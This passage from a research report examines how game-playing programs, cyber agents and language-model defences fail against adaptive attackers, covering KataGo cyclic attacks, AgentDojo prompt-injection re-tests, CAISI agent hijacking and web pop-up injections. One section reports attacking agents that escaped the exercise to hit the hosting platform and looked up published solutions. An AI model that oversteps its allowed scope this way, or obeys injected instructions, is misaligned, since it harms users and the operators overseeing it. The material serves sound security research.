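| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. Even so, the attacker was winning most games against a program that searched over 16,000 times as much as it did.

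These results set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the programs alternate colours and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is zero, and a 95.7 percent win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. KataGo's record against people and other programs had not suggested a figure that high. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

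The cyclic attacker took far more compute to train than the first one, about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version trained with 7.6 percent won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Wu has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it counts the same liberties several times. Information about liberties may travel around the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then rate the group as very safe. Rings are rare in ordinary play, so self-play does little to correct the error.

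### Other programs, and people

The attacker also played two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still choosing its moves as if it faced KataGo.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that the researchers did not run. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat FineArt, Sai, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

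The attacking program lost to beginners. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it in casual games. The researchers also put it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Its search modeled human opponents as if they played like KataGo. This error may have made it lose some games, though the researchers doubt it mattered much.

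So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays normally. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, such cycles should be rarer among the strongest players, but this one includes both novices and a program that no professional can match.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for about 1,150 more GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

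*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is a larger follow-up study of three defences. The table gives its main results, including the compute used to train each attacker, and any earlier attacker it was built from, as a share of the compute used to train its target. The study's estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher than the earlier paper's, so the original attacker's share falls from 14 to 10 percent.

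| Target | Target's visits | Attacker's cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on known attacks | 512 | 6% | 91% ("gift" attack) |
| Same | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Same | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more attacks | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Same | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
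| Same | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| New architecture | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Training on known attack positions worked well against those attacks. But in the study's headline result for this defence, retraining an attacker raised its win rate from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence. The paper doesn't give a search level for the 92 percent figure. The share of computing matches the attack on the May 2024 network, but the table gives that attack's win rates for heavy search, so the headline figure probably describes KataGo with less search.

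The December 2023 network also had a new weakness that did not involve rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, predicting that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids.

The second defence was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, the defending program trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the attackers it had faced, but the ninth attacker still won 42 percent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. All nine attackers used rings, with differences in details such as the size and place of the group inside that hardly matter to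 a human player. The defender seems to have learned each variant without learning the simple general rule, which is to capture the inner group before the attacker captures the ring.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. These networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might be bad at following a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, without retraining, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The retrained attacker's total training compute was 467 percent of the target's. The figure is so high because the target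 had had little training and the total includes all the compute used to train the earlier attacker. The retraining alone used less compute than training the target.

This result makes the architecture an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

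The nine-round experiment also shows that the program with better ordinary results can do worse under attack. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network beat the final defender in 66 percent of games. Yet it lost 97 percent of its games to an attacker trained for about 2,200 GPU-days, while the defender lost 59 percent to one trained for over 7,300. This supports the strong form of the claim about fixed-rule scores, but only for one pair of programs, one of which the researchers had deliberately trained for robustness, sacrificing some strength.

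Other comparisons give mixed results on whether stronger programs are more robust. In tests without search, an early KataGo network lost every game to a crude program that played random moves near the edge of the board, while the much stronger 2022 network lost fewer than half. But the transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its play improved.

### KataGo since 2024

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December network to its training data. By May, the cyclic attacker that had won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits was winning 3 percent, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits by building larger rings.

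That was the last KataGo network they attacked. The study did not cover the networks of a larger design that KataGo began releasing the same month. KataGo is still used and developed. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks instead of doing them, uses version 1.18.2 as a Go opponent, with a network of the same design as those attacked in December 2023 and May 2024. But it measures the agents' behaviour and does not test KataGo against these attacks.

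Today's KataGo may well be harder to beat than the 2024 version, but showing that would require training a new attacker against a current network. The old attacks stopped working in 2023 and again in 2024, and each time retraining produced a new attack that worked.

Other researchers have found partial improvements. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It beat a similar-sized convolutional program and handled a set of cyclic positions better, but it was still vulnerable.

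### The frozen target

The most obvious objection to all these experiments is that real attackers rarely get a private, unchanging copy of their target. Here the attacker could play as many practice games as its budget allowed, and its search could look up KataGo's likely replies.

The assumption of access is realistic for KataGo, because anyone can download it. Access clearly mattered, since the attacker that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo won only 6 percent against Leela Zero, which it had never played before. Keeping a program private therefore gives some protection, but Pelrine's wins show that this protection is limited. He learned the method from game records alone and used it against programs whose networks he could not consult during play. An attacker can practise on an open program and then use the same general method against a closed one.

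Freezing the target also gives the attacker an advantage that hiding the network would not remove. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes relatively little compute. Across their nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114. A defender who could spot a new attack and retrain at once might therefore keep up. They suggest testing defences that update during play, but in their own experiments the defender was fixed before the attacker trained against it.

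The defences also made the attacks harder for humans to carry out. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the attacks on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded with the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. But he won with the large-ring attack on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### More search

A second objection is that KataGo just needed more search. It did help. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of the ten.

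But attackers can adjust to search as well. An attacker trained against versions of KataGo that searched heavily set deeper traps. On average, 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's fatal mistake and the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a version that searched less. In five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, the researchers gave it a billion visits at the deciding moment, and it chose a losing move each time.

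Search protected some defended programs much better. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. The defender was still vulnerable at 4,096 visits, however, because the ninth attacker won 59 percent of games. Tseng and colleagues also warn that progress in training is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. An attack may therefore fail only because training stopped too early.

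Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that Go programs are unusually vulnerable, and the other evidence from Go does not settle this. Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method and used it on a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this method won 90 percent of games against the copy without search and 65 percent against it at 800 visits. They estimate that at 800 visits the copy ranked somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

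### Poker and StarCraft

Poker provides the best counterexample. Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself and, for each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. This total is called regret, and the program shifts towards the alternatives with the most of it. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies over time approaches a minimax strategy, as in fictitious play.

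In some smaller games, researchers can calculate a best response exactly instead of relying on a trained attacker. Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 for their program that plays heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win an average of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, which is too little to distinguish from zero with confidence in a lifetime of play. For this game, a good result in the laboratory carries over to every opponent who keeps to the rules.

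Winning at poker does not guarantee that a program is hard to exploit. That guarantee requires calculating how much the best possible counter-strategy would win against it. No-limit poker allows so many bet sizes that this can't be calculated exactly. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling used a simple search to put a lower bound on the exploitability of leading no-limit programs, and found that they approximated optimal play poorly.

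Vinyals and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, in a league of programs. The main programs were trained to beat all the others, while "exploiters" were trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank, above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with such a population may produce more robust programs than self-play does, but would require more computation.

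That is plausible, but AlphaStar earned its rank against people who had not used thousands of GPU-days to prepare for it, so the rank puts no upper limit on how exploitable it is. The nine rounds in Go also used dedicated exploiters, though only one at a time, and the final program still lost to new ones. A league with many exploiters would cover a wider range of attacks, but measuring how much wider would again require attackers from outside the league.

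Even poker's guarantee depends on the rules staying the same. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this with versions of Leduc, a tiny poker game used in research. An adversary could remove some of the moves normally available to a trained player. The player's average result fell to −2.32 when the adversary learned where to remove moves, compared with −1.03 when the same number of removals were placed at random, so most of the damage came from choosing the right moments. According to the paper, a strategy from counterfactual regret minimisation is not a direct defence unless the program retrains on the altered game.

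## Simulations with changed rules, and with opponents that never respond

Taking moves away from a poker program makes its game harder, so it can be expected to do worse. But a trained program's score can also collapse when the game gets easier, and added difficulty cannot explain that.

### Arcade games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this on Atari video games, a standard benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error. They edited the games' memory to create more than 200 variations. One stops all the cars in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. Another removes the monkeys and coconuts that kill the player in Kangaroo. A third shifts the shields in Space Invaders by as little as one pixel.

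Each program had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. It got no warning of the change and no further training, so the experiment did not measure recovery time. Every type of program scored lower over the roughly 30 variations in the main test. IMPALA, the most robust of the programs that learn from raw pixels, still averaged above expert human level. But it lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 variations chosen for comparison with people, and the other pixel-based programs did worse.

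About 130 people played the same 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs, because the researchers picked variations on which most programs did badly and people seemed likely to cope. People could also learn while they played, unlike the programs. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), found that programs mastered the changed games when trained on them.

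In Pong, for example, the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so a program can learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle instead of from the ball. In one variation, the paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the program, and the program plays worse. A human opponent could do the same thing within the rules at little risk, since there is time to move again once the ball comes back. Nobody could have detected this weakness from the program's high score against the built-in opponent.

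### Monopoly with unannounced changes

The US defence research agency DARPA built its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) around changes of this kind. Teams developed agents to detect and handle changes they did not know about in advance. The test games included Monopoly and physics games such as a copy of Angry Birds. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that the Monopoly evaluators kept their generator of changes secret, although they sometimes released a few examples they had already used to help the teams improve.

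*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for one Monopoly agent. An independent evaluator ran trials in which the agent played 100 games against three scripted opponents. In each trial, the evaluator introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The changes affected the classes of object in the game, the objects' attributes or how the game represented them.

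| Change | Agent detected it | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
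| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The results do not include a recovery time. An even share of wins in a four-player game is 25 percent, so the hard class changes removed nearly all of the agent's advantage. Five other kinds of change lowered its win rate by smaller amounts, and three raised it. How often the agent detected a change was a poor guide to how well it coped. It detected only a third of the hard representation changes but won more often after these changes than before.

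The agent that won more games under the normal rules also won more under eight of the nine kinds of change, falling behind only under the hard class changes. This is decent evidence that a fixed-rule ranking can hold when the rules change, at least when nobody aims the change at a particular agent. It counts against the strong form of the claim, that fixed-rule scores fail even to rank systems correctly.

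In SAIL-ON, evaluators chose the changes, and they wanted ones that the agents could not anticipate rather than ones that would hurt each agent most. The scripted opponents did not adapt. The Leduc poker experiment showed that a change does more damage when an adversary picks its timing, so SAIL-ON's averages may understate the damage an opponent could do by choosing the change.

Researchers have adapted chess programs to new rules by retraining them from scratch. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik tested nine variants, including chess without castling. They built each variant's rules into the program and trained a new network for it. They wanted to know which variants made good games, so their results describe play after full retraining, not how much worse the old network would have played under the new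 rules. This approach works well when somebody announces the new rules and allows time to retrain.

### Simulated network defence

In network defence, the change that matters most is a new attacker. CybORG is a simulator in which one program attacks a small computer network and another defends it. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, have used it to compare defenders. Entrants to the early challenges trained their defenders against scripted attackers the organisers supplied.

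Wolk and colleagues, whose entry came second in the second challenge, later tested their defenders more widely in *Beyond CAGE* (2022). The defenders did worse against an attack strategy they had never faced, even though it was less efficient than the ones used in training. This resembles the Atari result, where an easier opponent also led to a lower score. The defenders also did worse on altered networks, and how much worse depended on the alteration.

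Training against an attacker that also learns seems to help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes work that extended another simulator, CyberBattleSim, to train attackers and defenders together. These defenders held up better against sophisticated attackers. But after the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, the final defender still lost many games to a new attacker.

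These simulators also differ greatly from a company's computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that they contain a few dozen machines at most and their agents choose from short lists of abstract actions that do not transfer to real systems. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks, likewise finds that automated defenders mostly work in abstract simulators or follow fixed playbooks. A defender that fails against a new attacker in such a simulator has a real weakness, but success shows only that it can handle attacks the simulator allows.

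### General models on unfamiliar games

The Atari programs, the Monopoly agents and the CybORG defenders were specialists. General-purpose language models now do far better at games they have never seen. The main evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games.

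GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games were the same, but the setups differ in what the model can remember from one turn to the next. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

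OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends the adapted setup by arguing that the company trains and deploys its models with this kind of memory. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had struggled to learn over time partly because the test software discarded its reasoning and cut off its older history. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a truly general system should manage under the standard conditions, which also allow a fair comparison between companies. Both arguments are reasonable. The adapted score is probably the better guide to how the model will perform in OpenAI's own products.

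The choice of setup also affects how fast progress appears. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that these figures come from different setups. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still a very large gain for two months. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent, and models from Google and Anthropic had scored above 97 percent.

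GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in so few moves weakens one old argument for doubting AI in war, Cummings's expectation that systems would be extremely unreliable in uncertain surroundings.

### Stable rules and opponents who respond

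ARC Prize says that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. One of them is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a version of the test that let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This worked because the patrols follow a rule that stays the same however often the model uses it.

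That guarantee no longer holds when the opponent responds. Suppose a machine plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock 60 percent of the time and each of the other moves 20 percent. A player who works this out should always play paper, which wins 60 percent of rounds and loses 20 percent, for an average of 0.4 points a round. If a person who has been watching then replaces the machine and always plays scissors, the player's average drops to −1. The player understood the rules and read the evidence correctly, but acting on that evidence created a habit the opponent could exploit.

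The player could have avoided the loss by choosing each move a third of the time, but would then have earned nothing from the machine. Doing well against a predictable opponent can require a different strategy from staying safe against a responsive one, and the ARC games reward only doing well against a predictable opponent.

A fast learner can also notice that the opponent has changed and adjust. If the player spots the scissors within three rounds and switches to rock, the loss is small. The action count is therefore the part of ARC Prize's results that matters most for adversarial settings, because it measures how much experience a model needs before it understands its surroundings. However, the count comes from games that are not designed to mislead the player. An opponent who knows that the model is looking for patterns can show it a false one for as long as that is useful.

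### AI attackers against a network that does not respond

Security tests of AI often reverse the roles, so that the AI attacks and the defence stays fixed. The UK AI Security Institute runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours.

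In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much tougher network than The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

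| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the range to last much longer.

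The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access from the start.

The missing security team matters most here. Defenders can always choose to do nothing, so competent ones should do at least as well as no defenders at all. The attacker's success rate on an undefended range is therefore roughly an upper limit on its success against the same network with competent defenders. For GPT-6.2 Astra that limit is 100 percent, and the test doesn't show how far a security team would have reduced the success rate. Such a team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the attack. But many small organisations probably have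 nobody watching their networks overnight, and for them the test's assumption is close to the truth.

The result shows more about the network than about the attacker. Zero Energy's builders followed good practice, and their fixed controls failed in every completed run of both newer models. An organisation with similar controls should not count on them to stop an attacker of this ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the institute was already building harder tests with active defences.

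### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the comparison that Zero Energy lacks, though with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They had it attack the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender, which was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. On the two smaller exercises, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", markers hidden on the machines. On the larger ones, the score was the number of machines it fully controlled.

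| Network | Defence | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | One machine defended | 4 of 6 |
| | Every machine defended | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| | Every machine defended | 0 of 30 |
| Company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 in 12.2 hours |
| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 in 4.8 hours |
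| Two linked organisations | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0 in 6.9 hours |
| | alias2-mini | 0 in 4.7 hours |

An active defender can make a great difference. In the exercise with two organisations, Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. But the paper's abstract says that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent, and in several rows of the table the attacker did better than that. Defending one machine out of 30 achieved almost nothing. On the company network, the smaller model locked itself out partway through, and the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender. Even against Opus 4.6, the attacker gained control of the company's domain, the system that manages its user accounts, because the defender had left another system unsecured.

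Some of the successes should also be discounted. On the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, and the scoring did not penalise lost service. A real company could not keep its customers out for long. The exercise with two organisations compared defended runs of under seven hours with undefended attacks that lasted far longer in total. In one undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute alias2-mini's success there mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. An undefended session on the company network also ended with six machines, after some workstations crashed, so the drop from eleven to six may be partly due to chance.

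The defenders had advantages too. They started with administrators' passwords and full documentation of the network, and on the two larger exercises they had 30 minutes to prepare. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider this difference in knowledge realistic, since defenders know their own systems and intruders have to discover them. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, after which the smaller model is named, or Cyber Ranges, which supplied the larger exercises. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

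Most conditions had only one or two runs, so the results support only the modest conclusion that the same attacker can do very differently on the same network depending on whether defenders respond, how much of the network they cover and how well they respond. The experiment provides no estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger attacker than Opus 4.6, and a stronger model could also be a better defender.

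When defenders blocked them, some attacking agents widened their attack beyond the intended game to the platform that ran the exercise and the defender's own machine. In a separate test without defenders, a team of agents looked up published solutions, and the researchers threw out the five flags it had gained that way. They also added explicit limits to keep later attackers inside the exercise. The limits were sensible on shared equipment, but they ruled out moves that the agents had found for themselves and that a real intruder would be free to make.

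## Re-tests of AI defences by attackers who adapt to them

Like Zero Energy's fixed controls, many published defences for AI systems have failed once a capable attacker targeted them. The standard way to re-test a defence with a good published score is to keep its task and its definition of a successful attack, but replace the fixed attacks with an adaptive attacker. If nothing else changes, the difference between the two attack success rates shows how much the fixed attacks missed.

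### Image classifiers

Researchers developed this kind of re-test on image classifiers. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Many early defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding random noise or an abrupt rounding step before classification. The usual attack then failed, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly by estimating the gradient in other ways.

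Later designers knew they were supposed to test their defences against adaptive attacks, and many tried. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they took from leading conferences. This suggests that designers are poor at attacking their own work, but it is not a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 partly as teaching examples.

One approach that held up better was to train the model against a program that keeps searching for new attacks on the model's current version, instead of against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues credit this training with meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in it.

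### Twelve defences for language models

Attacks on language models are harder to automate, because changing a few words can have large and unpredictable effects. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues complained that most designers tested their defences on lists of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden.

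The re-test covered 12 defences of four types:

- Three prompting defences add instructions that help the model keep to the user's request.
- Three trained defences give the model further training on examples of attacks.
- Four filters use a separate model to screen text for attacks.
- Two secret checks run a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb, and rely on the attacker not knowing about it.

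The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, much as attacks on image models do. The second was a language model that wrote attacks and learned from the score each one received. The third, which the paper calls a search attack, used a language model to rewrite its most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a crowd of over 500 people in a public competition, who collectively beat every challenge. Each defence faced only the attackers that seemed most likely to break it, and none faced all four.

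The paper distinguishes three levels of attacker access: the model's full internals, its output with the probabilities behind it, and its output alone. The attacker that learned from scores also received the section of each defence's paper explaining how the defence worked, and the search attacker could see the filters' confidence levels.

Seven of the defences can be used with any model, and the researchers tested these on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. The table gives results for two of the four models they used. The static columns show the share of test cases in which a stock attack succeeded. The adaptive columns show the share in which the search attacker found a working attack within 800 queries, and the medians cover only those cases.

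| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
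| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

With GPT-5 Mini, every defence got a perfect score on the static test, and so did the model with no defence. A designer who ran only that test could have mistaken the model's own resistance for the effect of any of these defences.

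The table somewhat overstates the effect of adapting, because the search attacker got up to 800 tries at each case, while the stock attack is a single fixed text. Repetition alone would probably have produced some of the extra successes.

The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against this trained defence 2 percent of the time, but the search attacker succeeded 96 percent of the time. The attacker that learned from scores succeeded in 98 percent of cases against the prompting defence RPO and in every case against the trained defences Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past the secret check Data Sentinel every time, although Data Sentinel's designers had reported almost no misses.

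Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because each re-test followed the original paper's procedure. They wanted to show that current evaluations mislead, not to rank products. But the rows in the table share a benchmark, so they allow a rough comparison, although the researchers left out some cases for Protect AI.

With Gemini, the static test ranked the options fairly well. PIGuard and MELON had the lowest attack success rates on both tests, and the undefended model had the highest. But the static rates were far too low. PIGuard's rate rose from 0 percent on the static test to 71 percent on the adaptive one. The Gemini results support the weak form of the claim about fixed-rule results and count against the strong form. With GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave all the options the same score, so it could not rank them, while the adaptive rates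 ranged from 47 to 81 percent.

Two of the paper's conclusions go further than its figures. The first is that the prompting defences made agents no more robust, yet Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. Some of that drop may be chance, because results varied a lot between runs of the search. The researchers also expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini. The second conclusion is that all the filters made the agents substantially less useful. Protect AI and PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent, but with PromptGuard it still completed 72 percent.

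Tests of the MELON defence on the model Llama 3.3 70B show how much secrecy helped it. A search attacker that knew nothing about the defence succeeded in 76 percent of cases, while one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95 percent.

An adaptive attacker can also exploit the test instead of the defence. Against StruQ, the attacker that learned from scores found attempts that scored highly but had no bearing on the defence's robustness. A fully automated re-test could therefore make a defence look weaker than it is, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

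### Hijacking an agent on unseen tasks

CAISI's experiment also used the AgentDojo benchmark, in which each test case pairs a user's legitimate request with a malicious task that the attacker wants the agent to carry out. A red team's new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11 to 81 percent. The model was among the most resistant on AgentDojo at the time, and it withstood the older attacks far better than its predecessor had. Repeating only the old test would have shown this improvement but not the weakness to new attacks.

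The tasks the red team practised on and the tasks held back for testing both came from one simulated office workspace. AgentDojo normally counts one attempt per case, so repeated attempts can't explain the increase. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence about adaptation than a search that allows 800 attempts.

The same attacks worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. CAISI takes this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of an agent's environment. But all four environments belong to one benchmark, and a company's own system may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

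The benchmark's list of malicious goals was also too short. CAISI added three kinds: running a program from an unknown source, stealing data in bulk and sending automated phishing emails. The agent often complied with all three.

CAISI reported an average success rate of 57 percent for single attempts at five malicious tasks, but the rates for individual tasks differed widely. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which is a serious failure because it can enable other attacks. They succeeded much less often at the most elaborate task, which was to make the agent email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. But a company would care far more about one such success than about many harmless emails to a stranger.

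The increase to 80 percent over 25 attempts came from repeating the same attacks, which can work because language models' responses are partly random. An attacker who also revised the attacks between attempts might do better.

### Web agents

Designers of defences for newer kinds of agent still mostly test those defences against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page the agent visits. The pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, but its button leads to a malicious download or to a page that asks for a password or a permission. An attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types into the form or grants the permission before the defence raises an alarm.

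The fixed attacker used standard pop-ups. The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence and a small language model that rewrote the pop-up after each failure, up to ten tries per page. The researchers then tested the chosen version three more times and counted only those runs, so a lucky success during the search did not raise the attack's success rate.

The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded against agents that can read a page's clickable elements as well as see a screenshot. The older test is a benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious task.

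| Defence | Older fixed test | New fixed test | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
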